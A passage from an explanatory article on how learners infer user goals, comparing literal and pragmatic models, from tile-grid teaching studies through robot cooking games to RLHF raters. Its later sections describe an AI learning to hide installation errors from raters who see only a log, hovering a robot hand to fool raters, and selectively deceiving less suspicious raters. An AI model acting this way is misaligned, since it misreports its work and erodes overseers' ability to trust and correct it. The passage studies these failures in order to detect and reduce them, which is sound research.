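That threshold is specific to this example, since the theorem doesn't establish whether the gain or the loss is larger. If pedagogic users always walked on the grass when allowed, as in the original story, a pragmatic learner that saw someone on the pavement would become certain that the grass was forbidden. With even a few literal users, it would sometimes give the truth a probability of zero, making it infinitely worse than the literal learner. If only the learner's guess about the rule matters, the choice of level makes no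 difference. Both learners guess "forbidden" when they see someone on the pavement, and both are right 75% of the time with literal users and 87.5% with pedagogic ones. Before choosing a level, a designer therefore has to decide how much harm an overconfident learner would do.

The table also suggests that the user's level matters more than the learner's. Replacing a literal user with a pedagogic one improves the literal learner's score by 0.137. Making the learner pragmatic as well adds another 0.027, a fifth as much.

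### A test with people who were teaching

Milli and Dragan tested the ranking on data from *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016). In that experiment, 60 people moved across a grid of coloured tiles to a goal worth 10 points. Each of three colours (orange, purple and cyan) was either safe or lost the player 2 points, which makes eight possible sets of rules. Every participant knew the rules. Some earned money only for their own points, while the others also earned money for the points of a second person, who would watch their route and then cross a different grid.

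People only crossing the grid took efficient routes. People teaching took detours to cross several safe colours, stayed on safe coloured tiles when plain white ones were available, and walked in loops where two safe colours met. In another experiment, Ho and colleagues had people walk to one of three goals. People showing someone the goal approached it from the more revealing side in 1.8 of 3 trials on average, compared with 1.05 for people who just had to reach it.

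Milli and Dragan gave the coloured-tile routes to a literal learner and a pragmatic learner, and each guessed the most probable of the eight sets of rules. The literal learner modelled the user as Boltzmann-rational. The pragmatic learner's user model added a reward for each step that increased a literal learner's belief in the true rules.

As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic learner did significantly worse with people who were just crossing the grid than the literal learner did with people who were teaching. The literal learner also did slightly better than the pragmatic one with the people who were teaching. That difference was not significant, so the pragmatic learner showed no benefit even with the kind of user it was built for. It did better than the literal learner with simulated teachers who followed the user model exactly, so the real teachers must have differed from the model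 in some way that hurt the pragmatic learner more than the literal one.

Some participants in the teaching group may not have been teaching. The literal model described 89.7% of the literal group better than the pedagogic model did, but the pedagogic model was the better fit for only 70.0% of the teaching group. When Milli and Dragan simulated a group in which 70% were pedagogic and the rest literal, the pragmatic learner's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal learner's hardly changed.

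They also tried a model in which each person mixes the two ways of acting from step to step. The mixture that best fitted the teaching group as a whole had people taking half of their steps pedagogically. The pragmatic learner was 97% accurate with such users, but 90% accurate when each simulated person had the mixture that best fitted one real participant. Even a mixture with 1% of either way of acting predicted people's routes far better than a pure model, possibly because a pure model gives almost no probability to some of the steps that people took.

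These mixtures explain a drop of only about ten percentage points, and at 90% the pragmatic learner would still have been ahead of the literal one. Milli and Dragan attribute the rest of the drop to unknown ways in which people depart from the model. These departures are a more serious problem for the 57% rule than a wrong estimate of s would be. With 70% of users pedagogic, the rule would favour the pragmatic learner in the grass example, but it assumes that each user follows one of the two models exactly.

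The participants believed that they were teaching a person. People who teach an AI might follow the pedagogic model more closely or less.

### Better predictions, worse inferences

The pedagogic model predicted the teachers' routes better than the literal model did, but it was no better for inferring the rules. Replacing it with the mixture, which predicted the routes better still, didn't help the pragmatic learner either.

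Milli and Dragan explain how this can happen by separating two measures of a user model m. Its predictive likelihood is the probability it gives to the observed answers when the goals are known, and its inferential likelihood is the probability it gives to the true goals when the answers are known:

predictive: Π m(yᵢ | θᵢ)

inferential: Π m(yᵢ | θᵢ)·P(θᵢ) / Σ m(yᵢ | θ)·P(θ)

Their example has two goals, three possible answers and nine observations. People with goal 1 gave answer *a* twice and answer *b* once. People with goal 2 gave *b* twice and *c* four times. The learner's prior gives each goal a probability of one half.

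| | Goal 1: *a*, *b*, *c* | Goal 2: *a*, *b*, *c* | Predictive likelihood | Inferential likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | (2/3)⁶ · (1/3)³ = 0.0033 | (1/2)³ = 0.125 |
| Model 2 | 2/3, 1/3, 0 | 0, 2/3, 1/3 | (2/3)⁴ · (1/3)⁵ = 0.0008 | (1/3) · (2/3)² = 0.148 |

Model 1 predicts the answers four times as well, and in fact matches their frequencies exactly. But the answers *a* and *c* identify the goal under both models, so only the three *b* answers matter for inference. Model 1 gives even odds after each of them. Model 2 gives odds of two to one in favour of goal 2, which was the true goal in two of the three cases. (The paper has an exponent of 3 instead of 2 in the last cell. That appears to be a slip, since it would give 0.099 and contradict the paper's own conclusion.)

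In this example, the problem is the prior. The learner assumes that half of the observations came from people with goal 2, but two thirds did. Model 2's error about how those people answer happens to compensate for this. With the correct prior, model 1 would reach 0.148 and model 2 only 0.128. An exactly correct user model with the correct prior gives the best inferences on average, but every model of real people is wrong, even as it improves. Such a model can get better at predicting habits that people share whatever their goals, such as how often they walk in loops, while getting worse at predicting the differences that reveal those goals.

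Designers should therefore judge a user model by how well it recovers known goals, such as those they assigned to participants. They can also train the model directly for inferential likelihood, but that is harder to compute because its denominator sums over every possible goal.

### The case for a pragmatic learner

The main argument for going beyond a literal learner comes from work on robots that help people while learning what they want. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe this as a game in which a person and a robot both receive the person's reward, but only the person knows at the start what produces it. They prove that a person who acts as if alone, as a literal learner assumes, doesn't play this game optimally. It can be better to use a move to teach the robot, because a robot that knows the goal is more useful for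 the rest of the game.

In 2017, Fisac and colleagues computed the best strategies for a person and a robot in a simulated kitchen. In one example, the person wants soup but the robot thinks they want salad. The person pauses when someone making salad would have chopped spinach. A pragmatic robot infers from the pause that the person doesn't want salad, and the two make soup. A literal robot doesn't make this inference. With four recipes and a fairly reliable user (β = 5), a pedagogic user and a pragmatic robot made the right meal 97% of the time, compared with 46% for a literal user and a literal robot. With a very erratic user (β = 1), the figures were 29% and 24%.

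These results come from simulations in which each partner had the right model of the other. The simulations also changed the user and the robot together, so they don't show how much of the gain comes from the robot. Even two partners who both reason this way can misunderstand each other if they settle on different conventions. In an example from Fisac and colleagues, a person presses a red or a blue button to ask for a red or a blue object. Pressing red for the blue object works as well as pressing blue, if both partners expect it.

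Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made such games much faster to solve. Earlier methods searched through every rule the person might use to turn a recipe into an action. With four recipes and four actions, there are 4⁴ = 256 such rules at each step. But the person knows the recipe, so an algorithm can work out the person's reply to each of the robot's plans and ignore the other rules. In a test with three recipes, this cut the solving time from 395 seconds to 0.11 seconds.

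They also tested every combination of user and robot on a task with four recipes and three ingredients. The table shows how often each pair made the right meal.

| Simulated user | Robot expects pedagogic user, no errors | Robot expects pedagogic user, some errors | Robot expects literal user, no errors | Robot expects literal user, some errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedagogic, no errors | 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |
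| Pedagogic, some errors | 96% | 97% | 97% | 75% |
| Literal, no errors | 74% | 69% | 70% | 67% |
| Literal, some errors | 36% | 41% | 38% | 48% |

As in the grass example, success depended mostly on whether the user taught. With users who taught, a literal robot that expected no errors did as well as a pragmatic one. A literal robot that expected errors did worse, perhaps because it treated some of the teaching as mistakes. The pragmatic robot's small lead with literal, error-free users (74% against 70%) is probably chance, since the theorem rules out such a lead over a robot that responds as well as possible to literal users.

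Malik and colleagues then ran a pilot study in which 12 people cooked with both kinds of robot on a screen. The pragmatic robot's advantage was marginal overall (p = 0.08) and significant only in the hardest version, with five recipes. Ten of the 12 participants preferred the pragmatic robot. The conditions favoured teaching, because participants knew which robot was designed to be taught, and ten of them had a technical background. Many nevertheless reported behaving the same way with both robots. If people teach whether or not the robot is designed for it, a robot can benefit from interpreting their actions as teaching, at least in a task with two moves and a few possible goals.

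The kitchen and the coloured tiles support different conclusions about whether to trust a model of how people teach. In the kitchen, signals are hard to misread, for example when someone reaches for the one ingredient that only soup needs. On the grid of coloured tiles, people could choose among many routes, so they had more ways to depart from the pedagogic model. A designer can therefore trust such a model more when people's choices are simpler.

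### How sensitive inference is to a wrong user model

Other work examines how much harm an inaccurate user model does in general, without comparing levels. The most reassuring result is still from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which proves that the error in the inferred reward is at most proportional to the error in the human model. The proof assumes log-concavity, which roughly means that if a person likes an option less as θ increases, they don't start to like it more as θ increases further.

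Literal users often satisfy this condition, but the strategic teaching formula violates it. Suppose the car site assigns a 90% probability to a visitor wanting a car for €20,000 or less. A visitor who wants one at that price tends to click on the cheaper car. With β = 10, a visitor who wants to spend €25,000 clicks on the cheaper car only 25% of the time, because clicking on the other car moves the site's estimate toward €25,000. But a visitor whose price has almost no probability under the site's estimate clicks on the cheaper car about half the time, since neither click noticeably raises that probability. The probability of clicking on the cheaper car therefore falls and then rises as the visitor's price increases, so the proof doesn't cover a learner that models visitors this way.

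The same paper shows that errors can be very large without this condition. For any user model with continuous actions and any set of observations, there is a possible user who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts but whose goals the learner gets badly wrong. Such a user has to deviate from the model at precisely the observed actions, which is unlikely in practice. In data from ten people playing a Moon-landing game, the inferred goals became more accurate as the user model came closer to how people flew. The study didn't examine whether any of the players were teaching.

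Skalse and Abate (2024) are more pessimistic in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*. They object that the earlier proof measures error by the numerical distance between two reward functions, which can be tiny even when the two rank every course of action in opposite order. They use a measure based on those rankings and prove that no user model in which behaviour changes smoothly with goals, including the Boltzmann model, can guarantee accurate inference if people deviate from it even slightly. Accurate inference is also not guaranteed if the learner is slightly wrong about how much people discount the future or how actions change the world. A longer paper, *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), reaches the same conclusion for most user models.

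A learner is especially likely to be wrong about how actions change the world when users are strategic, because the AI is part of the world in which they plan and the learner has to model how they expect it to react. In Skalse and Abate's analysis, a wrong β does no harm when users are Boltzmann-rational, because it only rescales the inferred values. This result doesn't carry over to teaching users, for whom β multiplies the learner's belief instead of the value of the options.

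These are worst-case results that allow for every possible reward function. A learner that considers only a few candidate goals may be much safer, as Skalse and Abate acknowledge, provided the true goal is among them.

### Options for a designer

The simplest option is to take feedback literally. Ho and colleagues found that even a literal learner, a standard algorithm with no model of teaching, learned more from people who were showing a task than from people who were just doing it. *Towards properly implementing Theory of Mind in AI systems* (2025) warns against overestimating how deeply a human partner reasons, and suggests that a shortcut or a low level usually explains people's behaviour better. According to *Mind Your Theory* (2024), cooperating partners can manage with shallow reasoning, and there may be no correct level when partners differ. A literal learner is weakest with users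 who don't mean their answers literally, such as the visitor who clicks on a €35,000 car to get away from old hatchbacks.

A designer can also mix levels. In the grass example, a learner built to assume that half of its users are pedagogic scores −0.484 with literal users and −0.322 with pedagogic ones. It is at most 0.009 behind the better of the two pure learners, while the literal learner can be 0.027 behind and the pragmatic learner 0.037. The literal learner is best if fewer than 27% of users are pedagogic, the pragmatic learner if more than 77% are, and the mixed learner in between. The 70% in the coloured-tile data falls in that middle range, as does the 44% given by a direct conversion from economic games, though that estimate is unreliable. A mixture also helped in the word-search study with the passive and active user models, but it didn't help the pragmatic learner in the coloured-tile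 data.

Combining several kinds of feedback also offers some protection. *MAVRL* (2026) reports that a learner that did this compensated for most cases in which its model of one kind was wrong. A company might therefore check customers' ratings against their purchases, since customers have less reason to buy something just to send a message.

Inferring each user's level could improve the score further, but how much depends on the task. In the grass example, if half of all users are pedagogic, a learner given each user's true level would score −0.395, compared with −0.403 for the half-and-half learner. That gain of 0.008 is small given how many answers it takes to identify someone's level.

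Choosing the right level brings a much larger benefit when a mismatch makes cooperation fail completely. In *Adaptive Theory of Mind for LLM-based Multi-Agent Coordination* (Mu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), two language-model agents repeatedly chose between A and B and earned points only when their choices differed. Agents one level apart earned the maximum of 75 points. When two agents each expected the other to switch, both stayed where they were and earned nothing. An adaptive agent, which predicted its partner's choices at three levels and followed the level that had predicted best so far, earned 70 to 75 points with every fixed-level partner.

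Two of these adaptive agents, however, earned nothing together because each kept adjusting to the other. When they picked a level at random, favoring levels that had predicted well, they earned 64 to 68 points. A learner that infers its user's level could run into the same problem, since users also adjust to the learner. It should probably change its estimate gradually. The level also mattered less when there were more ways to succeed. With three options instead of two, mismatched agents earned between 35 and 66 points. Mu and colleagues studied agents that coordinate, not users who teach. Their agents also had an easier job than a learner that doesn't know what its user wants, because they could check every prediction against what the partner did.

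The last option is to help the user teach better. Milli and Dragan suggest building robots that are easier to teach, even if that means simpler ones. The grass example supports this suggestion, since better teaching gained five times as much as better interpretation. A literal learner that reacts predictably and shows what it has learned makes teaching easier, and its designer doesn't have to assume anything about whether people will take the opportunity to teach better.

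Designers can also help people answer in the way that the user model assumes. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested this with people who compared short clips of a vehicle collecting coins on its way to a goal. A learner can assume that people prefer the clip with more points or the one with better decisions, and these can be different clips. Training people to judge by one of these standards brought their answers close to it, but the effect disappeared when they had to apply the standard to a new task, perhaps because applying it was too tiring. Rewording the question takes much less effort and also helped, but only for some standards and settings. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues aim to change only how people express what they want, so a designer using these methods should check that people's goals stay the same.

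## Applying the levels to language models trained on human ratings

Chatbot developers have mostly chosen the simplest of these options, which is to take human ratings literally. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people called raters compare pairs of replies, and a neural network called the reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the chatbot to write replies that the reward model scores highly. The reward model's design assumes that raters follow the Boltzmann formula for two options. The formula has no term for what the rater believes about the chatbot, so it describes a literal user (level 1), and the reward model is a literal learner (level 2).

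This works well if raters are literal and see everything the chatbot did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote et al., 2024) cites a proof that unlimited comparisons would then determine the value of every course of action up to a constant, which doesn't affect which one is best. But many ratings depart from the formula systematically.

Some ratings don't express a preference. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that people answer questions on which they have no opinion, or construct a preference on the spot from cues in the context. In two RLHF datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was biased in particular directions, which no value of β can describe. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of prompts.

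It is also unclear whose wishes θ represents. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes one account in which raters should answer as they think the developers would, and another in which they provide evidence, for example about what their community prefers. Either kind of rater can still be a literal user, but the reward model then learns what that rater thinks other people want.

### What a language model believes

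Strategic users have beliefs about the learner's beliefs, but a language model has no obvious equivalent of the car site's probability distribution over prices.

The reward model is the part that learns from the raters' answers, but it is usually a single best-fitting set of weights, so it lacks the kind of uncertainty that expected information gain requires. Raters see the chatbot's replies, never the reward model. If the developers collect all the ratings before training, raters also can't watch their answers take effect, as visitors to the car site can.

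Within one conversation, the chatbot itself behaves more like a Bayesian learner. If a user rejects two formal drafts, it may write an informal one next, as though it had updated a belief about the user's taste. A developer could ask the chatbot what it thinks the user wants, or look for the answer in its internal activity, but the two methods may give different answers. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) cites work in which researchers could sometimes tell from a model's internal activity whether a statement was true, even when the model's output was false.

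It is therefore often more realistic to model raters' beliefs about the chatbot's behaviour, such as what it did and how a rating will change what it does next. These beliefs are enough for a rater to steer the chatbot, as they were for the planning user in the bandit model.

### Raters who want to shape the model

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study raters who want different things from the same AI and may misreport their preferences. They prove that existing methods give raters a reason to misreport, and that in the worst case a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In their example, one rater disagrees strongly with all the others and gains influence by exaggerating a preference about a feature nobody cares about.

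The usual way of pooling ratings has a similar weakness. According to *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026), it works like a Borda count, an election in which a candidate earns a point each time a voter ranks a rival below it. Voters can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last, and raters can likewise mark down a good reply that competes with their favourite.

These raters are strategic, but unlike teachers they compete with each other. A pragmatic learner would try to infer what each of them wants and correct for their steering. Kleine Buening and colleagues instead reduce the incentive to steer. Suppose three raters want replies of 200, 300 and 700 words, and the developer trains the chatbot to write the average, 400. The third rater can get 700 by claiming to want 1,600. If the developer uses the median, the chatbot writes 300 words whether or not this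 rater exaggerates.

Their algorithm estimates each rater's preferences separately, takes the median for each feature, and then allows for uncertainty by assuming the worst plausible values. Quadrupling the number of comparisons halves their bound on what a rater can gain by misreporting. However, they prove that any method that completely removes the incentive to misreport can, in the worst case, achieve only 1/k of the best possible average satisfaction, where k is the number of raters. Their algorithm avoids this limit by tolerating a small incentive and by assuming, roughly, that the AI can vary each feature independently.

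How often raters do any of this is a separate question. Participants in the ultimatum game and music player studies changed their answers when they knew they were training an AI, but they weren't professional raters. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) suggests a limit on one kind of manipulation, in which raters change how consistently they pick an answer. It proves that the effect this manipulation relies on is small when raters have clear preferences on every question the AI will face.

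A richer user model can also mistake steering for carelessness. *Users as Annotators* (2025) proposes learning from a chatbot's ordinary users by showing them replies from two models, one known to be better, and giving more weight to users who prefer the better model's replies. This method models how carefully people answer but not what they believe about the AI, so someone who deliberately favoured the weaker model's style to change the chatbot would look careless.

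### Raters who see only part of the work

Raters who answer honestly can still mislead a literal learner if they are wrong about what the AI did. Lang and colleagues give the example of an AI that installs software while the rater sees only a log. The AI first installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, which needs them. It can also add an instruction that hides error messages.

Suppose the drivers are worth 1 point to the rater, a successful CUDA installation 10 more, a failed one −5, and a failed one with hidden errors −6. The installation succeeds half the time. If the log mentions only the drivers, the rater thinks the AI is equally likely to have hidden a failure or never tried to install CUDA.

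| What the AI does after installing the drivers | True average value | Value as the rater estimates it |
|---|---|---|
| Tries CUDA and shows any errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any errors | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops | 1.0 | −2.0 |

Standard training teaches the AI to hide errors, because hiding them looks best to the rater. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation. If r is the extra penalty for hiding a failure, the AI learns to hide errors whenever the rater's suspicion is below 5 / (5 + r). Here r is 1, so the threshold is 83%.

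More suspicion can cause the opposite problem. If the installation succeeds only 10% of the time, the AI should stop after the drivers. But to a rater who is 90% sure that a silent log means a hidden failure, stopping looks worth −4.4, while a visible attempt is worth −2.5. Training then teaches the AI to attempt an installation that will probably fail, so that the rater can see nothing is hidden. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification. They prove that if the AI's actions fully determine what raters see, and standard training produces suboptimal behaviour instead of optimal behaviour that looks worse, the result involves deceptive inflation, overjustification or both.

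The remedy they explore is to put the rater's beliefs into the user model, so that the rater prefers log A to log B with probability

P(A over B) = σ(β·(Ḡ(A) − Ḡ(B)))

Here σ is the logistic curve again, and Ḡ(A) is the average value of everything the rater thinks might have happened, given log A. In four simulated cases where standard training failed, this user model produced the best behaviour in three, although Lang and colleagues attribute one of these to luck. In the fourth, the AI still hid errors. A successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the AI turned error messages off, so the ratings can't show which the rater prefers, and the learner may reward the wrong one. Where the ratings leave no such ambiguity, small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

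This rater doesn't fit neatly into any one level. Their answers aren't strictly literal, because they depend on a belief about the AI, but the rater isn't trying to influence anything. The matching learner is the ToM-1 learner that Callaghan and colleagues didn't need in their card experiment. It is useful here because a rater who sees only a log can be wrong about what they are rating.

### From courses of events to features

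No one reading a log assigns probabilities to every possible course of events, so Lang and Forré describe the rater's beliefs as a short list of features, such as whether a program works or has a security flaw. Their user model specifies which features are present, which ones the rater believes are present, and how much the rater values each. Given the first two, the learner can infer the third from the ratings.

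Suppose a rater values working code at 1 point and a security flaw at −5, and the learner is given the value of working code. The rater overlooks the flaw in a working program and gives it 1 point. A literal learner that detects the flaw infers that flaws have a value of 0. A learner that accounts for the rater's oversight gets no information about flaws from this rating, so any value would fit, even a positive one. If the rater then notices the flaw in a second working program and gives it −4, this learner infers the correct value of −5. The literal learner now has two equivalent programs rated 1 and −4, so its best-fitting value for a flaw is −2.5.

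Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ratings determine the rater's values if the rater's beliefs about the examples together span every combination of features that can occur. Raters can miss some flaws as long as they sometimes catch each kind.

Developers can't know a rater's beliefs exactly, but Lang and Forré show that they can use a broader model, provided it can represent everything the true one can and the ratings still leave no ambiguity. They suggest building it from two versions of a language model, one that represents what the AI did and one that represents how a human rater would interpret it. Developers would train a simple readout to predict ratings from the second version's internal activity, then apply the same readout to the first. To create the second version, they could prompt the model to think like a typical human evaluator, fine-tune it, or use an earlier and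 less capable copy.

Lang and Forré did not test any of this, and they call the imitation of the rater the most speculative part. A model may give the answers a rater would give while still representing the flaw internally, in which case the readout would learn from the wrong beliefs.

### How well language models handle nested beliefs

A language model acting as a pragmatic learner would have to track what the user thinks the model believes. At level 6, it would have to track what the user thinks the model thinks the user thinks the model believes. In theory of mind tests, questions about these are called second-order and fourth-order because they involve two and four layers of belief.

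*Beyond Belief Nesting* (You, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that counting layers can be misleading. For example, if Amy, Ben, Carol and Dan all watched someone move a cake, and saw each other watching, that one event settles where Amy thinks Ben thinks Carol thinks Dan thinks the cake is. The paper identifies the latest event that settles each stage of such a chain (Amy's belief, then Amy's belief about Ben's belief, and so on). The number of different events is the question's effective order. Only 2.5% of the fourth-order questions in Hi-ToM, an older benchmark, have an effective order of four.

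They then wrote a benchmark, HopToM, in which every layer of the main questions depends on a different event. The table shows how often four models answered correctly when asked directly.

| Order | GPT-6 Sol | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3 Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92.0% | 69.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% | 73.5% |
| 2 | 62.0% | 33.0% | 34.5% | 49.0% | 44.6% |
| 3 | 58.5% | 42.5% | 41.0% | 32.5% | 43.6% |
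| 4 | 32.5% | 16.0% | 17.0% | 14.5% | 20.0% |
| 5 | 36.0% | 21.5% | 16.0% | 14.0% | 21.9% |

The models did much better when they could reason at length before answering, averaging 60.5% at fourth order. In a small pilot, people had to answer without rereading the stories, and they got 33.3% right overall and about 9% at the two highest orders.

Models often answered wrongly because they stopped at too low an order. In two smaller models whose internals You and colleagues examined, half to three quarters of the fourth-order errors were correct answers to a lower-order question. A learner that made this mistake about its user would treat the user's belief about the learner's beliefs as a belief about the facts.

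HopTrace, the researchers' own method, divides the work between a language model and an ordinary program. The language model reads the story once and records who saw each event and who knew that they saw it. The program then searches these records separately for each stage of the chain. With extended reasoning, HopTrace raised average accuracy at fourth order to 83.2%. When the researchers supplied correct records for a subset of questions, the program answered all of them correctly, so the remaining errors on that subset came from the language model's reading of the story.

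A conversation between one user and one chatbot is usually easier than these stories. Both can see the whole text, so many deeply nested questions about it have an effective order of one. The answers can differ between levels when one side sees something the other doesn't, such as a log of what the AI did in the background.

### Answering questions and adapting to people

A model can describe a user's beliefs correctly and still fail to act on them. In 2024, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, in *Theory of Mind Benchmarks are Broken for Large Language Models*, found that many open models predicted a partner's behaviour well but struggled to adapt to it, even when the partner followed a very simple rule. In *DialToM* (2026), most models inferred speakers' mental states well but still failed to use them to identify how the dialogue would continue, and some scored no better than chance. Gemini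 3 Pro was an exception, with about 83% right. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that models' statements about others do not consistently predict the models' own actions.

Games measure the use of theory of mind more directly. In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models*, Sohail, Zhong and colleagues (2026) had models from 2025 play repeated games against programs that reasoned at different depths. In a version of rock-paper-scissors, GPT-5 adjusted its depth to the opponent and did better than human players. In the other game, an employee chooses whether to work or shirk while an employer chooses whether to inspect. GPT-4.1 averaged 18.5 points per round, and 27.8 when prompted to predict the employer's choice first.

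However, higher earnings don't prove that a model understood its opponent. The same prompt raised Gemini 2.0 Flash from 14.2 to 22.4 points, although its predictions were significantly worse than chance. Players that changed their choice more often tended to earn more, so the prompt may have helped some models just by making them less repetitive. As with people, a model's skill in competitive games may not carry over to cooperation.

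Some assistants already keep an explicit model of the user. *UserHarness* (2026) tracks what users believe, want and do, and changes the recorded beliefs only in response to evidence the user could have seen. It substantially improved results on theory-of-mind tests, though these only involve answering questions. In the workshop proceedings edited by Alon and colleagues, Kim, Islam and Goel describe SAMI, a deployed assistant that suggests contacts to students on an online course and has served over 11,000 users. In one of their examples, SAMI reads that a student works in Atlanta but was born in Seoul, and records Seoul as the student's location. The student objects, and SAMI corrects the entry and explains the mistake.

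SAMI is a literal learner because it doesn't model what students believe about it. But unlike the car site's visitors, a student who notices a false belief can say so instead of distorting an answer to another question to correct it. Much of the case for level 4 depends on users being limited to clicks, so it is weaker for an assistant that understands plain language.

### Exploiting what raters get wrong

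An AI rewarded for approval gains from any false belief in its raters that makes its work look better. Lang and Forré describe an early case from 2017 in which a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball because raters thought it was holding the ball. They also cite Wen and colleagues, who showed in 2024 that language models can mislead people who lack the time or skill to check answers and programs. They list Williams and colleagues' work from the same year among other studies of deception where people can't fully evaluate an AI.

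More recent work suggests that raters still make errors a model could learn to exploit. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) studied people who checked labels suggested by an AI. Those with a favourable view of AI left more of its errors uncorrected, while more sceptical people were more accurate overall, although they also changed more labels that were right. Trust in AI here has the same role as low suspicion in the CUDA example. The study didn't train an AI on the corrections, so it doesn't show that a model learned to exploit these errors.

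One response is to help raters see more. Lang and colleagues suggest mixing cheap ratings based on partial views with expensive ones based on full views, or letting raters question the AI about what it did. Lang and Forré cite a 2022 result in which model-written criticism helped people find flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed, though someone then has to check the criticism. Correcting raters' beliefs about the AI would also help. Lang and colleagues show that the problem disappears for a perfectly rational rater who knows exactly how the AI behaves, but training keeps changing that behaviour.

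Exploitation can occur without an explicit user model. The simulated AI in the CUDA example had no model of the rater and learned to hide errors only because the reward favoured it. But a user model could make the behaviour more selective. Suppose that half the raters are 50% suspicious of a silent log and half are 90% suspicious, with the values in the table above. Hiding errors earns approval of 4.5 from the less suspicious raters and 3.3 from the more suspicious ones, an average of 3.9, so an AI that can't tell them apart hides errors from everyone. An AI that can tell them apart hides errors only from the less suspicious raters and raises its average approval to 4.0. It deceives half as many people, but the raters most likely to investigate never receive a log with hidden errors.

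The effect of the user model therefore depends on which part of the system uses it. A chatbot trying to win approval can use it to identify people it can mislead. If the reward model instead uses it to interpret ratings, it can remove some of the reward for misleading people and help developers measure the problem. In the CUDA example, they could compare the 4.5 points that the rater sees with the 3.0 that the behaviour is worth. That comparison is only as good as the assumptions about the rater's beliefs, and it fails where the ratings don't determine the true value. But as with the overlooked security flaw, a learner with the right belief model can at least recognise what the ratings don't show.

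An explicit model also makes selective deception easier to test for. Developers could change a rater's entry from trusting to suspicious, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the AI starts showing its errors. If it does, they have found the deception and its trigger. If nothing changes, the AI may be honest, or it may be relying on another model of the rater in its weights that the explicit one doesn't capture. The second possibility is hard to dismiss because models' descriptions of people don't always match how the models act. Developers would therefore also have to compare how the AI behaves with real raters who check its work more or less closely.
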